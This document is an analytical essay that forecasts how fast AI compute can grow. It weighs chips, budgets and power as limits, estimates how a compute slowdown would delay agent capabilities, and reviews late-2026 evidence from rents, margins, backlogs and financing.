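The rates in the table describe annual additions. Growth in the installed stock slows more gradually because the stock contains many years of purchases. Suppose additions have long grown 2.5× a year and reached 1 unit in the latest year. The previous years added 0.4, 0.16, 0.064 and so on, for a total stock of 1.67 units. If additions then grow only 1.4× a year, buyers add 1.4 units in the next year and the stock rises to 3.07, or 1.84 times its previous size. The year after that, they add 1.96 units and the stock reaches 5.03, or 1.64 times its previous size.

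Growth in the stock of AI compute slows to 1.4× a year only gradually. At a constant growth factor *r*, the ratio of stock to annual additions settles at *r*/(*r* − 1), which is 1.67 when *r* is 2.5 and 3.5 when *r* is 1.4. As the ratio rises, the stock becomes 2.1 times as large as it would have been if its growth had dropped to 1.4× at once. That difference equals about 2.2 years of growth at 1.4×.

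Owners also retire old chips, which shortens the delay. The table shows how fast the stock grows each year if every batch is used for four years, six years or indefinitely.

| Years after additions slow to 1.4× | No retirement | Six-year life | Four-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.84× | 1.84× | 1.82× |
| 2 | 1.64× | 1.63× | 1.61× |
| 3 | 1.55× | 1.54× | 1.49× |
| 4 | 1.49× | 1.48× | 1.40× |
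| 5 | 1.46× | 1.44× | 1.40× |
| 6 | 1.44× | 1.40× | 1.40× |

Retirement makes almost no difference in the first two years, because the chips leaving service come from years when buyers added very little. If chips last four years, the stock's growth falls to match that of additions by the fourth year, and the extra factor shrinks from 2.1 to 1.6.

How long chips stay useful depends on what they are used for. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years for individual designs. Old chips then move to other work, such as serving users, so a four-year life is a better assumption for the compute available for frontier training than for the world's total compute.

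Two developers that buy the same chips could end up with different stocks, because a developer short of money has good reason to keep old chips running, while one short of power would scrap them sooner.

### When one limit replaces another

When two limits grow at different rates, the one that holds back compute can also change over time. Suppose chip production could support 100 units of new compute this year, growing 1.56× a year; developers' budgets could support 150, growing 1.4×; and available power could support 130, growing 1.68×. The numbers are invented, but the growth rates are similar to the estimates above.

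| Year | Chip ceiling | Money ceiling | Power ceiling | Compute added | Binding limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 130 | 100 | Chips |
| 1 | 156 | 210 | 218 | 156 | Chips |
| 2 | 243 | 294 | 367 | 243 | Chips |
| 3 | 380 | 412 | 616 | 380 | Chips |
| 4 | 592 | 576 | 1,036 | 576 | Money |
| 5 | 924 | 807 | 1,740 | 807 | Money |

Chips are the limit at first because their ceiling is lowest. Money becomes the limit after about 3.75 years, when its ceiling meets that of chips (ln(150/100) ÷ ln(1.56/1.4)). Power is never the limit, since its ceiling starts above that of chips and grows faster than the other two. When the limit changes from chips to money, yearly growth in additions slows from 1.56× to 1.4×, but the amount of compute added doesn't suddenly jump or drop. By year 5, buyers add 13% less compute than chip factories could have supplied, and by year 10 they add about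 half of what the factories could have supplied.

The date when money becomes the binding limit is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the money ceiling grew 1.3× a year instead of 1.4×, the switch would come after 2.2 years, and at 1.49× it would come after 8.8 years. Price-performance estimates for a frozen budget span this whole range, so even a forecaster who knew today's ceilings exactly could not name the year of the switch, and the limit that binds today is a poor guide to which will bind in 2032.

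### What slower compute growth would cost

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress in AI agents. They measure progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, which tests AI models' capabilities. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled about every seven months.

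Whitfill and colleagues assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency factor *A*. Better algorithms raise *A*, and developers find them by running experiments, which use compute *E*. The rate of discovery is

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here λ measures how much faster discovery goes with more experiments, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. With steady growth in *E*, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows λ/β times as fast as experimental compute, in logarithmic terms. The growth rate of the time horizon is then

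growth of horizon = ε × (growth of *C* + (λ/β) × growth of *E*)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and algorithms stay the same. If training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute, the horizon grows in proportion to that compute. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

To check that ε is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use the same algorithms. Across 30 data points and about four orders of magnitude in compute, a straight line on logarithmic axes explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks. Correcting for models with too little training data for their size raised this to 95%. The slope was 0.454, so with fixed algorithms, ten times the training compute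 gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. An earlier estimate puts λ/β, which reflects what the extra experiments contribute, at 0.95. With that value, ten times the total research compute gives a horizon about 7.7 times as long.

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which show compute growing at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. If compute follows those forecasts, an agent that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the trend suggests.

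Harder milestones are delayed more, because more of the growth they require happens at the slower rate. OpenAI's compute and time horizon have grown at nearly the same rate, so the horizon should take about as long to double as compute does. Suppose a developer's compute had been growing 3.3× a year, matching the seven-month doubling, when growth slowed. A task length that had been due one year later would instead take 2.7 years at 1.56× a year, 3.5 years at 1.4× and 4.5 years at 1.3×. A milestone that had been due four years after the slowdown would arrive more than three years later at 1.4× than at 1.56×.

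Developers train and experiment on their whole stock of compute, so its growth would slow gradually over several years, and later still for a developer with a growing share of world supply. But spending growth could slow before spending levels off. Epoch AI guesses that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between starting a project and releasing the product. OpenAI had over $15 billion of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would delay that to about 2035, with spending growing 1.5× a year on average.

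The slowdown could also cause longer delays than the main forecast indicates. In both model families, the largest models fell slightly below the line. When Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks rose from two years to seven. They do not consider the evidence decisive because it comes from only two families.

### Does research still depend on compute?

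The forecast assumes that compute, not research labour, limits how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out a software-only singularity, a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI improves AI software without more hardware. In a variant that includes human researchers, whose number at OpenAI grew 1.6× a year, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because the variant leaves out AI agents that do research.

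There are good reasons to think compute matters for research. As Denain and Wu explain, companies use much more of their research compute for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release than for final training runs. Epoch AI adds that much of the measured software progress may come from a handful of algorithmic changes that help more at larger scale. If so, a plateau in compute would slow software progress too, however productive researchers became. But estimates of software progress are very uncertain, and relaxing some of their assumptions changes them by almost a factor of ten. Whitfill and colleagues estimate 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 2× to 37×.

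Recent progress fits the model less well. The post *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons for models released since 2024 have doubled about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as the trend that Whitfill and colleagues used. Epoch AI also finds that progress on several measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived in 2024, though progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have. If compute growth did not double as well, the ratio of horizon growth to compute growth has changed, and a forecast based on the old ratio overstates the delay.

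METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was a more direct test. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

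Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that, if labour did not matter and training compute kept growing 3× a year, experimental compute would have to grow about 23× a year to make progress 1.9 times as fast. Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing 4× a year. The calculation treats points on the index like logarithms of task length and ignores the time that algorithms take to respond, but correcting these simplifications would not come close to closing the gap. If METR is right about the speed-up, compute cannot be the only input that matters.

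Including models from all developers reduces METR's estimate to 1.4, and by the same method experimental compute would need to grow about 7× a year. A company could sustain that for a year or so by moving chips from serving customers to research. METR also warns that its estimate covers well-specified tasks and that models are nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report similar difficulty measuring public models.

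How much AI labour it takes to produce such a speed-up depends on how labour and experiments combine. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that algorithms are only one of the two factors in effective compute. For capabilities to improve twice as fast while training compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve perhaps 2–3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must work 4–9 times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she puts the labour speed-up needed by now at around 10×. Anthropic staff informally reported about 12×. In a July note, METR (2026) had guessed that doubling the overall pace of research and development would take a labour speed-up of about 3.5×, which fits a slightly larger weight on labour.

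Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this reasoning gives AI too much credit, because a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In the model he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI made researchers five times as productive and Anthropic also gave them five times the compute, labour would account for 55% of the gain in logarithmic terms. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44%, in line with his conclusion that AI's share is below half. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but this does not contradict his argument, which concerns compute for experiments.

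Outsiders cannot settle the question from the published report. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. He also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. The acceleration happened while Anthropic's compute was growing fast, so it is weak evidence about what AI researchers could achieve with a nearly flat supply of chips.

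Suppose a plateau cut compute growth from 3.3× a year to 1.4×. By a rough estimate from Whitfill and colleagues' variant with labour, effective research labour would then have to grow about 9× a year to keep task lengths on their old trend. OpenAI's staff grew 1.6× a year. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would cover roughly one year of the required growth. AI researchers also run on chips, so their output could keep growing 9× a year only if better software let each chip do far more research every year.

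## Whether the three limits are independent

Each growth rate in the last section assumes that one input is scarce and the other two are plentiful. The obvious objection from economists is that all three limits are really one budget limit, because money buys power stations and chip factories, and a shortage of either raises prices, so each dollar buys less compute.

The objection holds to the extent that supply responds to price. Suppose chipmakers produce ε% more when the price of chips rises 1%. Spending is price times quantity, so a 1% rise in spending buys about ε/(1 + ε)% more chips, and higher prices absorb the rest. If ε is 0, doubling the world's spending doubles the price and adds no chips. If ε is 1, doubling spending adds 41% more chips, and if ε is 4, it adds 74%. Chip supply is therefore a separate limit from the budget when ε is near zero and stops being one when ε is very large.

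### Two routes to about 1.5×

Nesov and his critic argued over this in the comments below *Slowdown After 2028*, the post that forecast growth of 1.4× a year under flat budgets. The critic thought Nesov's breakdown into dollars and compute per dollar depended on accidents such as chip designers' profit margins, and proposed another:

training compute = compute per unit of chip area × chip area made worldwide × share used in the run × length of the run

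For the next three years, the critic expected compute per unit of chip area to grow 1.35× a year, the area made for AI 1.65× and the share used in the largest run 1.5×. Together these give about 3.3× a year, close to Nesov's 3.55×. Two of these gains would then run out, because shifting TSMC's leading production lines to AI is a one-time gain and no developer's share can rise forever.

After that, the critic expected output to grow at least 1.2× a year. For combined growth to be as low as Nesov's 1.4× a year, compute per unit of area would have to improve only about 1.17× a year, roughly half its present pace in logarithmic terms. The critic's central guesses were 1.3× for output and 1.2× for compute per unit of area, which combine to 1.56×. Growth would then slow by a factor of 2.8 instead of Nesov's 3.7.

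The critic first suspected that Nesov was wrong to hold profit margins fixed, then realized that margins could fall only once. The critic then thought that 1.3× might be too high, or that it might be wrong to assume budgets would not grow at all. Nesov answered with his comparison to the telecoms projects of the dot-com boom, which implies a budget six times as large by 2050. The critic then compared the two forecasts, 1.3 × 1.2 and 1.1 × 1.4, and found that both came to about 1.55×.

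The two methods count the same compute, so they have to agree if all their inputs are right. Their agreement is less impressive than it first appears, because it requires a dollar to buy 1.17 times as much chip area each year as the year before (1.4 divided by 1.2), or 14 times as much by 2045. Nesov had said that wafers were getting more complicated to make, so the cost per unit of area probably would not fall.

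In a more plausible breakdown from a later comment in the thread, compute per unit of chip area grows 1.25× a year and area per dollar grows 1.1×, so compute per dollar grows nearly 1.4×. Most of the 1.1× would come from a one-time fall in Nvidia's margin and the rest from manufacturing getting about 5% cheaper each year. But if chip area also grows 1.3× a year, spending has to grow 1.18× a year, or 17-fold between 2028 and 2045. Nesov's budget grows sixfold over 22 years, which is only 1.085× a year.

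With Nesov's budget and the later comment's prices, chip area would grow about 1.19× a year and compute about 1.49×. Nesov's own figures give 1.52× before the critic's rounding. Both estimates are closer to 1.5× than 1.55×, so the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive in 2046 or 2047 instead of 2045.

### World supply and one company's budget

Nesov accepted the arithmetic but not the method. He thought chip supply mattered more for the worldwide build-out of AI compute, and did not see how it set a single company's budget. He called a company's share of the chip market a ratio of "two unrelated numbers" unless the share was close to an extreme.

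A small buyer, such as a company that takes 2% of the world's AI chips, can double its purchases by adding 2% to world demand, which barely affects the price. How much it can afford depends on its revenue and its investors.

But the leading developers are now large buyers. If OpenAI and Anthropic together reach a quarter to a third of the world's AI compute and both plan to double their capacity, the world would need a quarter to a third more compute. Other users would have to give up chips, or factories would have to make more. Nesov's exception for extreme shares would then start to apply, and his method would need a forecast of chip supply to estimate how much compute the developers' money will buy.

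The critic's method has the opposite weakness. Its forecast that chip area will grow 1.3× a year for two decades assumes enough spending to pay for the chips, because chipmakers expand their factories only if they expect customers to buy the output.

### Margins and scarcity prices

When chips are short, much of the extra money goes to chip sellers as profit. If the shortage ended and those profits shrank, the same budget would buy more compute. Several commenters gave this as a reason to expect faster growth than Nesov does, and one estimated the possible saving at 30–60% of the cost of a data centre.

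Nesov used a cluster of 1,024 H100s to calculate an upper bound on the savings from buying servers at cost. The cluster cost about $49,000 per chip including buildings and power, of which the servers were $33,800 and the network $8,200. If 90% of the server price were profit, a buyer who paid only the cost would save about $30,000 per chip, or 62% of the total. He later used SemiAnalysis's breakdown of a $50 billion, one-gigawatt data centre to estimate that Nvidia's margin was only about 25% of the data centre's cost.

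| What disappears | Saving | Compute per dollar | Years of growth at 1.4× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all the profit on H100 servers | 60% of system cost | 2.5× | 2.7 |
| A quarter of data-centre cost | 25% of site cost | 1.3× | 0.9 |
| Nvidia's whole gross margin (75%) on $22 billion per gigawatt | 33% of site cost | 1.5× | 1.2 |
| The same margin, counting only the chips | 75% of chip price | 4× | 4.1 |

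The last row accounts for the largest estimate in the thread, a fourfold gain. That gain applies to the price of a chip, but a developer also has to buy buildings, cooling and power equipment, which do not carry Nvidia's margin. For a whole site, the gain is worth roughly one year of growth.

Nesov added in the replies to *Slowdown After 2028* that if chips became cheaper, companies would buy more of them rather than spend less. A fall in chip margins before 2029 would therefore make the systems built during the boom larger and the slowdown afterwards look sharper.

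Nvidia's gross margin has not shrunk so far. The company reported 74.8% for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up from 73.4% a year earlier, while its revenue doubled to $115.8 billion. Its chips therefore sold for about four times what they cost to produce. This is weak evidence of a shortage, because a company with few strong competitors could charge as much without one.

The gross margin forecast for the next quarter is lower, at 71–72%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). At the midpoint, production costs would take 28.5 cents of each dollar of sales instead of 25.2, a rise of 13%. Rising costs have also led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Costs often rise when a new product launches, and Rubin has just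 started to ship. But the increase also fits a memory shortage, in which memory suppliers take a larger share of the profit.

### Whether flat chip sales would slow chip research

The case for growth of 1.4× a year under a flat budget assumes that chips keep improving after sales stop growing. Another reader asked Nesov why he was confident of that, since chip progress seems to need ever more research and sales pay for the research. If spending on chips stopped rising, Nvidia's research budget would stop rising too, and the reader expected efficiency gains to "drop to near zero".

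Nesov replied that he had used the 1.4× trend as a starting point to adjust from and was not confident it would hold. He thought the number of transistors on a die had mostly stopped growing, but price-performance had stayed on trend, and nobody had ever been good at predicting what would sustain it next. Advances in chipmaking take many years, so the 2030s might still benefit from money spent in the 2020s. If the trend failed, the slowdown would be worse than he had forecast, though he expected spending to keep rising slowly as more people adopted AI.

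*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) examines the research behind Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. It adds up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides by the pay of college graduates to get the number of researchers the money could hire. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while transistor counts kept growing at a steady 35% a year. Research productivity, the growth per researcher, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. Under narrower and broader definitions of relevant research, the fall ranged from 8-fold to 26-fold.

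These figures support the reader's worry but not the drop to zero. Suppose each gain makes the next one harder, and research effort stops growing when spending does. If *g* is the growth rate before the freeze, in logarithmic terms, then after *t* years

growth rate = *g* ÷ (1 + *h* × *t*)

where *h* is how fast progress starts to slow. Bloom and colleagues' estimate makes *h* 6.8% a year. A lower value comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation in which the growth of hardware efficiency depends on research spending. Its default settings make *h* about 2.1% a year, because each improvement adds less to the difficulty of the next. The table applies the first value to Nesov's 1.4× a year and the second to GATE's own starting rate.

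| | Bloom and colleagues' estimate | GATE's default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth at the start | 1.40× | 1.32× |
| After 10 years of frozen research | 1.22× | 1.26× |
| After 20 years of frozen research | 1.15× | 1.21× |
| Years to improve 2,000-fold, no slowdown | 23 | 28 |
| Years to improve 2,000-fold, frozen research | 54 | 38 |

The first decade of a plateau would therefore be only moderately worse than Nesov's forecast, but the second 2,000-fold increase could come in the 2060s or later instead of 2050. In GATE's full equation, progress also slows as chips approach a maximum efficiency, set at 100,000 times the starting level. This alone lowers growth by a fifth after a tenfold improvement.

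Research could keep growing even if sales level off. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include its research, were $9.2 billion in the latest quarter, or 8% of revenue. If they grew 6.8% a year faster than wages for 20 years, they would reach about $35 billion a quarter, less than half of its current quarterly operating profit of $77.5 billion. Nvidia could pay for that growth by accepting lower profits. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the latest quarter.

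Falling chip margins would give developers a one-time gain in compute per dollar, but would also shrink the profits that could keep research growing once sales are flat. Phone sales could also help pay for better transistors, though they are a weaker source of money than they were, now that high-performance chips bring in most of TSMC's revenue.

Progress may also depend on more than money. *Below the Surface* (2026), a study of how science changes, warns that Moore's law is slowing both because production costs are rising and because devices are approaching the size of atoms, and that the two causes are hard to separate. Extra research spending would do little against a physical limit. However, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that AI researchers as capable as humans could more than offset the falling productivity of research, though it considers the outcome unclear. The 1.4× rate is best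 read as what happens if research keeps growing modestly. If it does not, 1.2× a year is a reasonable guess for the later years of a plateau.

### Money takes years to become capacity

More spending cannot immediately relieve a shortage if the missing input takes years to build. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho estimated how the wait grows with a developer's investment in compute.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Estimated lead time |
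|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times rise by four to five years over a ten-thousandfold increase in investment, so Edelman and Ho use a rule of about one extra year for each tenfold increase in compute. Their argument also assumes that investors will be cautious, scaling up about tenfold at a time and checking the returns from each step before paying for the next. Longer construction times delay these checks, so spending grows more slowly even when money is available.

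Edelman and Ho's estimate of the effect is rough. Their essay's main estimate is a year per tenfold increase, but a later passage treats eight months as the expected figure and four as possible. They also point out that developers could shorten the wait by applying for permits before they have the money, or by judging returns from benchmarks instead of waiting for sales.

Data centres are going up faster than estimated. The essay's estimate for Meta's Hyperion site was late 2029 or 2030, but Epoch AI now expects it in 2028. xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days, when one to two years was normal. Chip factories have not sped up in the same way. New lines depend on machines that ASML takes 12–18 months to deliver, and factories built in the United States between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years, not counting permits.

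The delay matters more when demand grows faster. If demand for compute grows 2.5× a year and a factory takes two and a half years to build, demand will have grown tenfold by the time the factory opens. At 1.4× a year, it will have grown only 2.3-fold. Suppliers therefore have to build for a forecast, and a cautious forecast leaves buyers with a larger shortage when growth is faster.

Buyers can reduce this risk by committing early. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. The $390 billion would cover more than three years of output at the latest quarter's production costs, or a little over a year and a half if those costs keep nearly doubling each year. Commitments of that length give a supplier reason to add production lines, but they do not shorten the time it takes to build them.

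### Paying more to expand faster

Economists often represent the same problem as a cost instead of a delay. In *GATE*, AI compute becomes more expensive the faster the world adds it. If *x* is the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the average cost of a unit of new compute is higher than the cost of an unhurried purchase by a factor of

((1 + *a* × *x*)^χ − 1) ÷ (χ × *a* × *x*)

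Here *a* is a timescale, set to 2 years by default, and χ, set to 4, controls how steeply costs rise. GATE also assumes that 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, so even keeping the stock constant requires steady purchases.

| Yearly growth of the world's AI compute | Cost of new compute, compared with an unhurried purchase |
|---|---|
| None, replacement only | 2.3× |
| 1.4× | 5× |
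| 2.5× | 14× |

With these settings, slowing growth from 2.5× to 1.4× would cut the price of new compute by a factor of 2.8. A spending plateau would then bring a one-time gain much like that from a collapse in margins. The two gains partly overlap, because high margins are part of the extra cost of growing quickly.

GATE's default settings look like they make the cost of compute rise too steeply with growth to fit recent years. The stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, yet compute became cheaper. One reason is that GATE ties the cost to the growth of AI's own compute, while AI chip production was growing by taking over existing factory lines and memory. The equation should fit better once little remains to take over and every extra chip needs a new machine.

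GATE treats the limit on expansion speed as a cost rather than a delay, so a sufficiently rich investor can buy any speed. In practice, no amount of money would have got a new chip factory running within six months of the order. In the model, investing $25 trillion in AI today would be optimal. Edelman and Ho call that result dubious, partly because GATE does not explicitly include steps that have to happen one after another.

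### When the limits are separate and when they merge

The two ways of modelling expansion suit different periods. For about two years after a jump in demand, the supply of advanced chips hardly responds to price, so chips are a separate limit and extra spending mostly raises margins. The supply of power responds sooner because developers can buy turbines or build where the grid has room, but these options meet only part of their needs. During this period the right forecast uses the lowest of the three ceilings, as the critic's approach does with chips.

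After about five years, new factories and power plants can open, and any remaining scarcity mainly raises prices. Nesov's approach fits this period better because money can then buy almost any input. Its compute-per-dollar figure has to include the cost of power and new factories as well as chips. Energy efficiency may still reach a physical limit that more spending cannot change, and ASML's suppliers may need longer than five years to expand.

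A plateau in spending would hasten the shift from chips to money as the binding limit, because factories ordered during the boom would open after demand growth had slowed. If the compute they could supply kept growing 2× a year while demand grew only 1.4× a year, supply would be 2.4 times demand after two and a half years. Prices and margins would fall until buyers took the extra chips or factories stood idle. Chips could therefore be the binding limit right up to the plateau, and developers' budgets could replace them within two or three years.

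## Which limit binds at the end of 2026

Prices, queues and idle equipment can identify the binding limit, which growth figures cannot. When buyers run short of one input, they bid up its price and wait for it, while the other inputs sit idle.

| What is short | Chip prices | Rents for running chips | What piles up | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Rise | Rise | Powered halls without chips | Willing |
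| Electricity | Fall once buyers run out of sites | Rise | Chips without power | Willing, mostly for sites with power |
| Paying customers | Fall | Fall | Chips and halls without users | Wary |
| Investors' money | Fall | Rise | Chips and half-built sites | Unwilling |

GPU rents do not reveal whether chips or power are scarce, because a rented GPU is already plugged in. Telling the two shortages apart requires evidence of idle equipment. Money can also be the limit in two ways. Customers may not want more compute at its price, or they may want it while investors refuse to pay for building it. After Alphabet's results in October 2026, the analyst Luke Lango called its trouble a "how do we pay for it" problem, not a "nobody wants it" problem, as Gerut reported in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026).

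### Rents and order books

AI chip rents have risen. In a well-supplied market, the rent on an old chip should fall about 29% a year, halving in two years, because new chips give about 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year. But Nvidia said on its November earnings call that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips at twice the original price, and that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch, according to a machine-written summary by DoNews (2026, in Chinese). If the old contracts ran for two years, the renewals cost about four times what the trend would predict.

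Nvidia benefits when its chips look scarce, but market prices also point to a shortage. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. An H100 rented out all year at the lower price would earn $24,000, nearly the price of a new one, four years after Nvidia released the model.

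Blackwell rents are further above cost. On 28 November the implied rental price of a B200 was $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Epoch AI's cost model estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year, or about $2.40 an hour for each of the 400,000 B200s it could run. Even if the owner scrapped the servers after three years, the cost would be about $3.70 an hour. Large customers on long contracts probably pay much less than $9.52, so the gap overstates what owners earn, but it is too wide to be consistent with a general glut.

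Cloud providers also have long order backlogs. Amazon's cloud division says its capacity is sold out into 2028, according to *Hyperscalers Stack* (2026), an industry guide from the small newsletter Second Order by TKN. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported that Microsoft has $677 billion of contracted revenue it has yet to earn, 73% more than a year earlier.

Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110% in a year. Nvidia expects its total revenue to grow about 75% in fiscal 2028 (roughly calendar 2027), according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If price-performance improves 1.40× to 1.49× over that year, that revenue would pay for about 2.5 times as much compute as the year before, the same growth as now.

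Memory is probably the scarcest part of a chip, since its price had tripled by early 2026 and little new factory space is due before late 2027. Klein (2026) finds in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that tight supplies of GPUs and memory are drawing investment further up the supply chain. That investment should eventually end the chip shortage.

### Signs of a glut

The newest evidence is more mixed. Late in 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. In the last week of November, the implied price of a B300 fell 5.7%, to $10.85 an hour. But the B200's price rose 4.7% that week, and the prices of the H100 and H200 rose too. A general loss of demand would probably have lowered all four prices.

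Elon Musk said in early December that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs that don't need fast networking and rising sharply for large clusters with fast links, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026). Customers who wanted at least 1,024 GPUs could not get enough even at a premium. Musk's company SpaceX rents out about half of its compute, so he has an interest in high rents, but his account would explain why some prices rose while others fell. If he is right, much of the surplus is of little use to frontier developers, who train on large linked clusters.

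Export rules may have added to the surplus. DoNews reports that Nvidia now requires at least 51% of the service under new cloud contracts outside China to go to non-Chinese customers. Owners who had counted on Chinese customers would then have to find others.

Growth in spending on AI models also slowed. Paid use, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process), rose 79% from October to November while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Spending therefore grew 8%, down from 40% the month before. But 8% a month is 2.5× a year, as fast as the compute of chips sold has been growing, and one month is weak evidence of a trend.

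### Chips waiting for power

Microsoft has had enough money to buy more chips than it could install. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a late 2025 podcast interview that the company's main problem was a lack of powered buildings, and that it could end up with chips in stock that it couldn't plug in. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft invested about $45 billion, including leases, instead of the planned $50 billion, because other companies delivered computing sites late. It still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending). It also cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion, as Fitzgerald reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

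A lack of money cannot explain that shortfall, and a lack of power may not explain all of it either, since shortages of labour or equipment can also delay a site. Second Order by TKN names electricity as the limit for Google and Meta, power and cooling for new GPUs as the limit for SpaceX, and chips as the limit for Alibaba and Baidu, which American export rules affect. The binding limit can therefore differ between companies in the same month.

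Owners have strong reasons not to leave chips idle. If price-performance improves 1.4× a year, the $30 billion of computing hardware in a gigawatt site loses about $8.6 billion in value in the first year. That is $0.7 billion a month, more than the site's electricity costs for a year. Owners who expect a delay will try to postpone delivery, so a power shortage may leave few idle chips. SpaceX, for example, has leased $40 billion of GPUs and will start paying only when they arrive in 2027.

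A better measure would be the time between a chip's sale and its first use, though outsiders can only estimate it. If that time were getting longer, it would be strong evidence for a power limit.

Developers also pay far more for a site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment on order than for an empty plot of land. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines five data-centre projects for Anthropic, three of which belong to TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, companies that had secured power to mine bitcoin.

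### What lenders ask of Anthropic

The same study uses Anthropic to test the money limit. In November 2025 Anthropic said it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was less than $9 billion. Lenders have since committed nearly $50 billion to the programme, more than five times that revenue. They arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged.

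Most of the money pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows $34.5 billion in about 16 instalments, buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. Broadcom then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

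| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

The B notes pay 2.75 points more than the A2 notes. Part of that gap compensates investors for being repaid last, so the whole gap is an upper bound on the value of Broadcom's promise. The extra interest matters little to a developer. On a five-year loan with equal yearly payments, a rate of 8.5% instead of 5.75% raises the payments by about 8%. Less than three months of progress in price-performance would offset that increase. Money would limit compute mainly if lenders refused to lend more, and much less if they raised rates.

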